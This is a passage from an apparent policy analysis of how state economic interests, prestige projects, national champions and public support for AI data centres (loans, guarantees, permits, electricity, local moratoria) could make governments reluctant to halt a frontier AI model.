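The economic motive is clearest in arguments about regulation. In November 2025 Trump complained online that state overregulation threatened the growth that AI investment was bringing. On 11 December he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the Commerce Department found too burdensome, and called for a proposed federal law to override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

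The order fits Lindblom's account, but ordinary lobbying could explain it equally well, because AI companies and their investors had lobbied for a federal override. Its effect was also limited, because a president cannot repeal a state's laws. Just over a week later, New York's governor signed a law regulating frontier developers.

The European Union had a similar argument about growth. Its AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose staff or assess borrowers. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness that heavy regulation was holding back its technology companies, and dozens of European companies had asked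 for a delay. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The amendment also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images.

The postponement did not cover the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU eased the rules that affected many of its own businesses and kept those that mainly affect a few large developers. Most of these developers are American, so withdrawing one of their models would cost the EU far less than it would cost the United States,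 and would not show that a government would stop a model built by its own companies.

### Voters who would accept slower growth

Lindblom's argument depends on voters punishing a government for lost investment. Yet Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. According to The Business Times, large Democratic gains in the November 2026 midterm elections and growing public concern made safety laws more likely to pass.

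People who say they accept slower growth may change their minds if they lose their jobs, but the AI boom has created few jobs. Furman estimates that building data centres has lowered unemployment by only about 0.1 percentage points. Most of the gains in wealth go to rich households, since the top fifth by income hold 72% of American wealth, as Knightley notes. Many voters also dislike data centres. In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*, economists expected the election results to make data-centre construction slower and more expensive. They thought any harm to growth would come largely through falling share prices and lower spending by the well-off.

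A stock-market crash would still hurt people with retirement savings, and officials might fear it more than a fall in construction. But the November sell-off did not deter Congress from considering tighter export controls. Ten days later, lawmakers were still negotiating to add three bills to the annual defence legislation, including one that would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

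## Prestige and national champions

Governments fund some technology because other people will notice it, even though it adds little to safety or growth. In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), Lilach Gilady explains this using the economist Thorstein Veblen's 1899 account of *conspicuous consumption* among the rich, who buy expensive things because the expense shows their rank, so demand can rise with the price. Gilady finds the same pattern in flashy space programmes, weapons that their owners cannot maintain, and a fighter plane so cheap that its price put buyers off.

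*Prestige* is a state's standing in the eyes of others. In a review for the Independent Institute, Jessica Trisko Darden stresses that Gilady separates prestige from power and treats it as a matter of rank. Countries cannot all rank first, though they can all grow richer at once. Prestige also needs an audience, so a secret Moon landing would have brought none, though a secret weapon may still win a war.

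### The Moon and the French bomb

Project Apollo, the American programme that landed astronauts on the Moon, cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, over four times as much as the Manhattan Project. Musgrave and Nexon, in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (2018), consider what evidence each possible motive would have left in the records. Leaders who wanted security or growth would have expected military or economic returns that justified the cost. Leaders who wanted prestige would have acted after a loss of standing, and would probably have stopped once that loss no longer troubled them.

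The records fit prestige as the motive for the Apollo programme. Yuri Gagarin, a Soviet pilot, became the first human in space on 12 April 1961. The next month, the head of the space agency NASA and the defence secretary advised President Kennedy that such feats bring prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value is marginal. Kennedy wanted the smallest goal that would convincingly beat the Soviets, and NASA told him that only a crewed Moon landing was a safe bet. In a recorded meeting in 1962, he said "I'm not that interested in space" and that beating the Soviets was the only justification for the expense. President Nixon ended the programme in 1972, after the United States had won the race and relations with Moscow had improved.

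Kennedy sought prestige partly because he feared that allies and newly independent countries would lose faith in the United States, and his budget officials listed NASA alongside military and diplomatic spending. Prestige can therefore serve security, and a government may not know which of the two it is paying for. Nixon could end Apollo because nobody could be first to the Moon again. Frontier AI has no agreed finishing line, so a government that wants to be first can always try again with another model.

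France's nuclear weapons are a harder case, because they clearly had a military use. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) gives three explanations for such programmes: states may want protection from an enemy, officials, soldiers and scientists may push for a project that benefits them, or leaders may see the bomb as something a modern great power has, much as poor countries set up national airlines that lose money. President Charles de Gaulle told one strategist that the only important question was "Will France remain France?" Historians often trace the French bomb to the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt, but France had begun secret weapons research in 1954 and funded a prototype in 1955. Italy, Belgium and Norway faced much the same Soviet threat and did not build a bomb.

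Sagan concedes that security explains the largest number of cases, including the Soviet, Chinese and Pakistani bombs. A reply to him, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that security concerns also lie behind the domestic politics and the symbolism. The lesson for AI is to look for government actions that security and growth do not explain.

### Signs of a prestige project

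One sign that a government is seeking prestige is that it cares more about being first than about having something useful. Kennedy would not have spent as much to land on the Moon second. This sign is harder to interpret for AI, because a general who expects AI to give a decisive advantage also wants to be first, for reasons unrelated to prestige.

Ceremony is another sign that a government is seeking prestige, although governments also hold ceremonies for useful projects. It is stronger evidence when the project consists of little else, or when the government is celebrating something that others were already doing.

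The clearest sign of a prestige motive is spending on a domestic model when a better foreign one is available. A government can defend this spending as protection against losing access to foreign models, and the American order of June 2026 that barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 gave it a good argument. But it could also protect itself by downloading a foreign model with published weights, which the developer cannot take back, and running it on its own computers. A government that rejects this option may want engineers who know how to train models, or may fear hidden flaws in foreign ones. If neither is the reason, it is probably paying for prestige.

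### Stargate and "super intelligence"

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies said they would spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The money was private, and construction had begun at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024. Trump presented the plan as a sign of confidence in the country under its new president. Elon Musk, then a close ally of Trump and a rival of OpenAI, said the companies did not have the money.

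The ceremony was about prestige, but OpenAI needed the data centres' computing power whether or not a president announced it. By September 2025 the companies had named sites for nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity. The third sign does not apply, since the leading models were already American. Trump contributed his own reputation, which was now tied to a project his government did not control.

The renaming of AI is a purer case. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that he signed it after a White House meeting with technology executives. Agencies must use the new name in letters, websites and reports, and under the order the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old one. Trump said SI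 was far bigger than the internet, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

The order did not make any system more capable or more available. For now, "super intelligence" (SI) means whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. An official letter could therefore use the term for a program that forecasts road traffic. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes the aim as improving AI's public image, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The order was therefore aimed at American voters as much as at foreign rivals. The new name does not seem to have impressed voters. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces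 AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's commentary, mentions a poll in which 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

The name could still make restraint harder. Proposals to ban superintelligence but not ordinary AI depend on telling the two apart, and an official who has to call all AI super intelligence will find that distinction hard to write down. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition and to consider whether it should replace the definition of AI used in existing laws. Trump accepted a mild form of restraint the same day, when he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a committee of each board. Crowell & Moring point out that the accord is voluntary, and that its text says only that it may make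 sense "over time" to turn the promises into law.

### Sovereign models

*Sovereign AI* means AI models or compute that a state wants under its own country's control. Many governments now support a model of their own, with sums that look large in a national budget and small beside the American companies' spending:

| Country | Backing | A leading model | Performance or origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 530 billion won ($390 million) of public money for competing teams | K-EXAONE, from the electronics group LG | 32 points on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026, when the best American models had about 50 |
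| India | 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for a national AI programme, only part of it for models | Sarvam 105B, from the start-up Sarvam | Trained from scratch, with an emphasis on Indian languages |
| United Arab Emirates | State research institute and university | Falcon 180B and K2 Think | Falcon was among the best open models in 2023; K2 Think (2025) started from a Chinese model |
| France | A public bank's investment in Mistral, and €109 billion of mostly private pledges for AI in general | Mistral Large 3 | Sixth among open models on the ranking site LMArena at its release in December 2025, according to Mistral |

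Artificial Analysis scores models on an index that combines many tests, while LMArena ranks them by users' votes, so their scores are not comparable. Neither puts a sovereign model level with the frontier. The four largest American spenders planned to invest enough in 2026 to match South Korea's entire budget for sovereign models about every five hours.

South Korea comes closest to a clean test of the prestige motive. Its government asked for models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, and planned to eliminate teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's biggest search company, because Naver's model contained a component trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver could run that component on Korean computers indefinitely, so excluding it did little to protect the country from losing access to foreign AI. The decision made sense if the government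 wanted to call the model Korean, or wanted Korean engineers to learn every step.

In May 2025 the Indian company Sarvam released a model built on one from Mistral, and critics asked what was Indian about it. In February 2026, at an international summit that India hosted, Sarvam presented models it had trained from scratch. Apart from any prestige, a model that works well in Hindi or Tamil is useful, and American developers have less reason than Indian developers to perfect one.

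The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want AI that works and are willing to buy it abroad, but they also want models under their own names. The Emirates' K2 Think, which its makers launched as a national achievement, started from Alibaba's Qwen, and the country had also agreed to host a huge data centre for OpenAI. Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, the day before Trump arrived on a state visit in May 2025.

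These governments will seldom have to decide whether to halt the world's most capable model, because they do not have it. Their national champions matter more when these governments help write the rules for everyone's models.

### Mistral and the AI Act

A *national champion* is a company that a government favours as its country's representative in an industry. In Lindblom's account, officials worry about investment in general, but officials with a champion worry about one firm. They have presented it as proof of their country's standing, so its failure would embarrass them. They also need its advice, because few other people in the country know how to build what it builds. And the firm can claim that any rule that burdens it helps foreign competitors.

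Mistral was founded in Paris in April 2023. Its early investors included Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, and one of its founding advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft regulated uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not address *foundation models*, the general systems on which developers build products. In response to ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to make developers of foundation models assess and reduce risks before release. That month, O helped to organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives objected.

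By late October the negotiators had roughly agreed on a tiered system, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models. On 10 November France, Germany and Italy told the other governments that they opposed binding rules for foundation models of any size, and the Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting. A week later the three governments circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish basic information about each model and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code. Journalists in Brussels reported that Mistral had lobbied for this position, and that Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, had lobbied the German government. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not the models underlying them.

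On 8 December the negotiators reached a deal that differed from what the three governments had asked for. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. All these duties are binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order models withdrawn from the market.

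The champions did win some concessions. Developers who publish their weights under an open licence, as Mistral did, are exempt from most of the documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. The threshold for systemic risk was also far above anything Mistral had released by then, and a code of practice became the main way to show compliance. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, still warned that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent", and France held out until February 2024 before accepting the text.

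Mistral's lobbying probably does not explain everything. Italy took the same side without a comparable champion, many European manufacturers disliked the Parliament's version, and American companies lobbied too. But France fought hardest over the part of the law that affected Mistral, which had recently become its favourite, and that timing suggests the lobbying mattered. The disputed rules were mild. They required testing and paperwork, far less than a halt, yet the dispute over them nearly defeated a law that had been in preparation for more than two years.

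The champions soon changed course. Later that February Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and released its best model without publishing the weights. Members of the Parliament who had heard it plead for European independence were furious. In 2024 Aleph Alpha turned away from competing to build large models. Mistral signed the code of practice in July 2025, a week after Mensch had joined other executives in calling for a two-year pause in applying the Act. By then the French government had tied its reputation more closely to the company. Macron had gone on television in February 2025 to tell people to download Mistral's assistant instead of ChatGPT.

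### Standing from restraint

Prestige can favour restraint as well as building. Sagan's best example is Ukraine, which inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed and had given them all up by 1996. In the 1960s a nuclear test brought a country admiration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, had changed that by the 1990s, and a new nuclear state would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea. Ukrainian officials argued that giving up the weapons would raise their country's standing. American money and the threat of economic isolation also influenced the decision, and Sagan thinks the norm would never have taken hold without the support of the most powerful states. Russia has since invaded Ukraine twice, which gives other countries a reason not to follow its example.

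For a time governments competed for this sort of standing in AI. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had just announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own as the summit opened. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral, promised to say in advance which risks would make them stop developing or deploying a model. Britain's wish to look like a leader in safety produced something useful, an institute with early access to some frontier models and staff who could test them.

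But the summit hosts gave up very little. Canada, Finland and Austria supplied the most troops for United Nations peacekeeping in 1990, and Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda did in 2018. Gilady argues that once many countries were sending peacekeepers, it took too little sacrifice to set any of them apart, and the richer states lost interest. The same reasoning suggests that each new summit brings its host less credit. It also suggests that a government would gain far more from halting its own best model, but only if other governments admired the halt. If they saw it as weakness, the government would lose both its lead and its standing.

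France called its February 2025 summit the AI *Action* Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain explained that the text did not address national security sufficiently or give enough practical clarity on governance. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes kept testing models, with more attention to cyberattacks and weapons.

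India named its own meeting, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI *Impact* Summit. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the closing declaration, which was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading AI's benefits. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

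## How states finance, permit and power AI data centres

A government can drop a slogan or skip a summit more easily than it can cancel a loan, a lease or a power station, and AI developers need this material support more than speeches. Private companies pay for most of the data centres that train and run frontier models, but they often cannot get electricity, permits and land quickly, and governments control much of that supply. Each kind of support gives a government something different to lose if it later wants to halt a model.

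### Grants, loans, guarantees and tax breaks

Grants are the simplest kind of state funding. The British government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI and got about 5,400 Nvidia chips that it can lend to researchers. It risked wasting the money, since chips age quickly. But a grant gives officials no financial reason to protect the recipient, because the money is already spent. The government gains such a reason if it swaps the grant for shares, as the United States did with Intel.

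A government can lend money to a borrower and collect interest, or it can guarantee a bank's loan by promising to repay it if the borrower cannot. Guarantees tempt officials because they cost almost nothing at the start, but they can make a halt expensive. Suppose a state guarantees a $10 billion loan to a developer and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will have to repay all of it. The expected cost is $500 million. If halting the developer's best model would raise that chance to 30%, the expected cost becomes $3 billion. Ordering the halt would therefore add $2.5 billion to the treasury's expected costs, and its officials would know that beforehand.

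American energy loans have mostly gone to infrastructure that any customer could use. In July 2026 the Energy Department approved a $3.26 billion loan for roughly 100 power-line projects in Texas (Patteson 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years. The lines and the reactor would still be useful if the government halted an AI model.

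Tax breaks cost more than they seem to, because no one has to vote on the spending each year. Texas's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment now costs the state more than $1 billion a year, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. At Abilene, the first Stargate site, Oracle representatives promised in return 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year for the city, even after the tax reduction. But Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, notes that The Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. The main risk is that governments give up tax revenue to attract a company that would have built there anyway.

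A government can also sign an *offtake agreement*, a promise to buy something before it exists. The developer can then borrow against the promise. Britain said in November 2025 that it would spend up to £100 million as the first customer for AI chips from British start-ups, though it may end up with worse chips than it could have bought elsewhere. If a government made such a promise for a model or for computing time, it might have to keep paying after its own officials had ordered a halt, unless the contract allowed it to withdraw.

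### Land, permits and electricity

Trump signed an order to speed up the building of data centres on 23 July 2025, the day his administration published the AI Action Plan. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, about a tenth of the output of a large nuclear reactor. It also covers the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that data centres depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

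The commerce secretary was to organise loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements for these projects. Other agencies were to look for existing exemptions from environmental review and could publish timetables for faster decisions on a public dashboard. The order also tells agencies to presume that the government does not substantially control a project if federal aid covers less than half of its cost, so the aid alone does not require a review.

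The government gets faster construction but risks pollution or conflict with residents that a slower review might have avoided. It also gives up an opportunity to influence the models that companies train in these data centres, because the order sets no conditions on them. The order's rule on reviews gives the government a reason to limit its involvement in projects it helps to pay for.

Governments have more control over data centres built on public land. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as sites for AI data centres. All four come from the country's nuclear programme and have space, guards and nearby power lines. Private developers are to build there at their own expense, but the government remains the landlord and could include lease terms on model testing or inspections.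 President Biden's order of January 2025 had provided for leasing federal sites on condition that developers arranged clean electricity and met security requirements, but Trump's order revoked it.

Electricity is the scarcest of these resources. Under the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a power plant to run for up to 90 days in an emergency. In May 2025 he ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its owner had planned to close it, and he renewed the order into 2026. The department cited a shortage of reliable power, which it expects data centres to worsen. Environmental groups answered that there was no emergency and that the orders mostly protected coal. By the end of September 2025, keeping the plant open had cost its owner $80 million more than the plant earned, a loss that customers across several states, including households,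 have to cover.

The government can also decide which company gets electricity. In southern Ohio, SoftBank is developing a 10-gigawatt campus that could cost more than $500 billion, including chips. The US government controls the campus's electricity supply, which Japan is funding under a trade deal, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was helping to choose who would get it, according to Mint's *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing*. An official making that choice could favour friends, or developers who accept safety tests.

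### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the largest American attempt to use frontier AI for the government's own work. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Energy Department runs it. It is meant to connect the department's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratory instruments to AI models, which would suggest hypotheses, design experiments, run simulations and analyse the results with much less human work between the steps. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads it, wants to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

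By the Genesis Mission's first anniversary, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. These contributions in kind may cost the companies much less than the value they assign to them. The Defense Department alone was on track to provide over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

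The mission chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for example, will make a digital model of a fusion machine to learn how to run the real one. Research teams usually keep their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. These terms are sensible for science, but they give the government no influence over the frontier models involved.

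The US government risks becoming dependent on AI companies. The Energy Department's partners in the Genesis Mission include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), so the department would be among the first to suffer if the government halted one of their models. It could switch to another supplier, unless researchers had built their tools around a single model.

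Congress has been less eager than the White House to fund this work. Both chambers refused a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A draft from the Senate's spending committee allowed at most $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, and lawmakers had until 11 December 2026 to agree on a figure. Gil said funding limited the mission. Even the full $5 billion, which covers more than one year, is less than 1% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

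### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". A backstop, which is a promise to pay if the borrower cannot, would have let OpenAI borrow more, at lower interest, for data centres it could not yet afford. Tangermann's *No Bailouts* recounts that she withdrew the remark almost at once, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

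David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. According to Dataconomy (2025), he said the government would help with permits and power generation. OpenAI had meanwhile asked for broader help, proposing in a policy paper that AI data centres qualify for tax incentives meant for manufacturers, as Tom's Hardware pointed out.

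In a letter introduced by the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to step in. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) rejected comparisons with banks, arguing that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

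Sacks and Albergotti are probably right about models, since customers of a failed developer could move to a competitor within weeks. But the developer's debts could cause losses at other companies. Horowitz reports in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that the International Monetary Fund counted 14 deals since 2023 with about $650 billion of borrowing behind them. In these deals, companies often invest in their own customers, who borrow more money to buy chips or computing from them. If one large customer stopped paying, its landlord, its lenders and the chipmaker would all lose money. Sacks wrote later in November 2025 that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession.

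In July 2026 Nvidia was negotiating to provide the kind of guarantee that Friar had in mind for the government, covering about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease the Ohio campus. If OpenAI could not pay the rent, Nvidia would have to, so officials who wanted to halt OpenAI's best model would also have to consider the effect on Nvidia.

Lenders may expect a rescue whatever officials say, which would leave the government with a commitment it never voted for. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, has about $50 billion of debt. By late November 2026, insuring that debt against default cost roughly $13 a year for every $100 insured. Nobody would pay that much if they were confident that Washington would rescue the company. Investors may expect the government to treat OpenAI and Nvidia differently, though, because they are larger.

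Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that an AI bailout is already under way. They use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief for struggling companies. They count as covert both a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 and a signal from the financial regulator that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements. But easier permits would help many projects unconnected to AI, and most of the large AI companies were not struggling when the Senate voted. The exemption fits Block's description better, because it would help companies sell risky debt.

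### Europe, Britain, the Gulf and India

Other governments offer many of the same things, but differ in how much of the money is public and how much has been built.

| Programme | Announced sum | Public money | Capacity promised | Running, or due to run, by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion, public and private | The EU offers up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match it | Four or five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each | None |
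| Britain's AI Growth Zones | Up to £30 billion, private, for the north-east zone alone | £5 million a zone, and cheaper electricity for some zones from April 2027 | At least 500 megawatts a zone | No zone near 500 megawatts |
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | No official total | G42, a company with close ties to the state, is building it | 5 gigawatts, including 1 for OpenAI and its partners | 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
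| Humain, Saudi Arabia | About $77 billion, by the company's estimate | The sovereign wealth fund owns the company | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 by 2034 | Two sites of up to 100 megawatts each due in early 2026 |
| India's shared computing | 45.6 billion rupees ($550 million) | All of it, as a subsidy of up to 40% of the rental price | 10,000 chips at first | More than 38,000 chips for rent by the end of 2025 |

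Announced capacity is a poor guide to how much has been built. Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings at Abilene by September 2026, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 618 megawatts. A modern AI chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, so India's 38,000 chips would use less than a tenth of that. India still reached nearly four times its first target, because it pays part of the rent on chips that private companies own instead of building its own data centres. Some Chinese cities similarly give start-ups vouchers for computing.

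The EU's plan looks underfunded. Four or five gigafactories would together need 600 to 750 megawatts. At the Ohio project's price of about $50 billion a gigawatt, €20 billion would buy less than half a gigawatt. The public share is also so small that private investors will decide whether anyone builds the sites.

Britain gives AI data centres priority in planning and grid connection, but very little cash. It would lose hardly any public money by halting a model, though ministers who had promised jobs in the north-east would be embarrassed. Public and private money are harder to separate in the Gulf, because G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. The Gulf campuses also depend on American chips, which need American export licences. *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that in November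 2026 Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" against American companies that build data centres abroad, saying that China would otherwise take the data centres. He had celebrated the Abu Dhabi campus on a state visit 18 months earlier. If he applied the threat to the Gulf, he would be restricting data centres to keep AI from a rival, regardless of whether the models were safe.

### What gets locked in

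*Lock-in* occurs when past commitments make it hard to change course. The best-known cause is money already spent, which economists call a *sunk cost*. It should not affect a decision, because the money is lost either way. But stopping halfway can still lose money. If a campus has cost $8 billion, needs another $2 billion to finish and would then be worth $5 billion, finishing it makes sense even though the project as a whole was a mistake. Officials who approved it also have a reputation to protect, so they may continue even when finishing no longer makes sense.

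Guarantees constrain a government more than money already spent, because they create future liabilities. As the example of the $10 billion loan shows, a halt can leave the treasury with a bill. The federal government has avoided such guarantees except in a few energy projects, and its refusal in November 2025 preserved some of its freedom to halt a model. Nvidia's guarantees could remove that freedom if the government felt obliged to rescue Nvidia. According to Horowitz, Trump has also talked of taking a stake in the company, which would expose the treasury directly to losses from a halt.

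Local economies depend more on data-centre construction than on the finished building. Kern reports that Abilene's sales-tax revenue ran 34% ahead of the previous year through May 2026 and that its rents rose by nearly 50%. Much of that increase will fade once the builders leave, whatever happens to the models, so a mayor who wants the boom to last needs another campus.

Power plants last for decades, far longer than chips. If a utility builds a gas plant for one data centre and the data centre closes, the utility's other customers may have to pay for the plant. Texas tried to prevent this in June 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to make data centres pay the full cost of their electrical infrastructure (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). Making developers pay protects residents and also makes it cheaper for the state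 to stop a project.

None of these commitments protects a particular model, because another developer could use the buildings and the chips in them. If, as Sacks argued against a bailout, other companies would take the place of a developer that failed, the country could also do without one developer's model for a while. A halt becomes much more expensive when it stops many developers at once, or when revenue from one model pays most of the rent on a huge campus. OpenAI's lease in Ohio would come close to the second case.

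Data centres also give a state some of the leverage that Carlsmith saw in compute, because utilities can disconnect them. In Texas, Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large new users to accept disconnection in a grid emergency. A regulator could not lawfully use that power to stop a dangerous model, but operators already have the means to disconnect large users and know how to use it. Utilities cannot cut the power of companies that generate electricity on their own sites.

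### The Texas pause and the local moratoria

On 3 August 2026, less than a year after describing Texas as the country's AI epicentre, Governor Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, to let no data centre move forward until they had audited all of them. Requests to connect had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them from data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The grid's record demand, set that July, was 91 gigawatts (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026). Much of the queue was speculative. Developers had applied for the same project in several places, and the commission's chairman had said in June that a lot of the demand would never arrive.

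Abbott's stated reasons were grid reliability, water and the cost to residents. He also had trouble getting basic facts. Only 28 of the 377 companies that the commission asked about their water and power answered, according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. The new audit required details of tax breaks, electricity, water, noise and ownership. By early December, 95% of projects had replied to its survey of more than 250 questions. But only six of more than 400 projects were willing to let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

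The pause had large gaps. It did not apply outside ERCOT's territory or to projects that generated all their own power, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Developers therefore had a reason to install gas turbines, which meant more pollution nearby and less control for the state. In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. In October, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, campaigners found that the environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits through an automated filing system that nobody had changed to reflect the pause. The agency then suspended the permits and shut the system down.

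In an October poll by the University of Houston, 79% of likely Texas voters wanted limits on the number of data centres, and in a national exit poll 76% opposed a new one in their own community, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. On 3 November Governor Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a full moratorium until the legislature passed new laws. Thirteen days later the environmental agency resumed normal reviews, although ERCOT did not plan to finish the audit until 10 December. The first permit seems to have gone to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, for a $24 billion project.

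New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had imposed a year-long statewide pause in July. The winning candidates for governor in Ohio and Georgia also called for moratoria. *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk* cites an estimate by the analyst Gordon Johnson that Hinojosa's victory immediately put about 13 gigawatts of planned capacity in Texas at risk. He expected projects with "power, permits and steel" to continue and those with power but no state environmental permits to be delayed by 12 to 18 months. He thought projects with neither would probably move to Louisiana or Oklahoma, or disappear.

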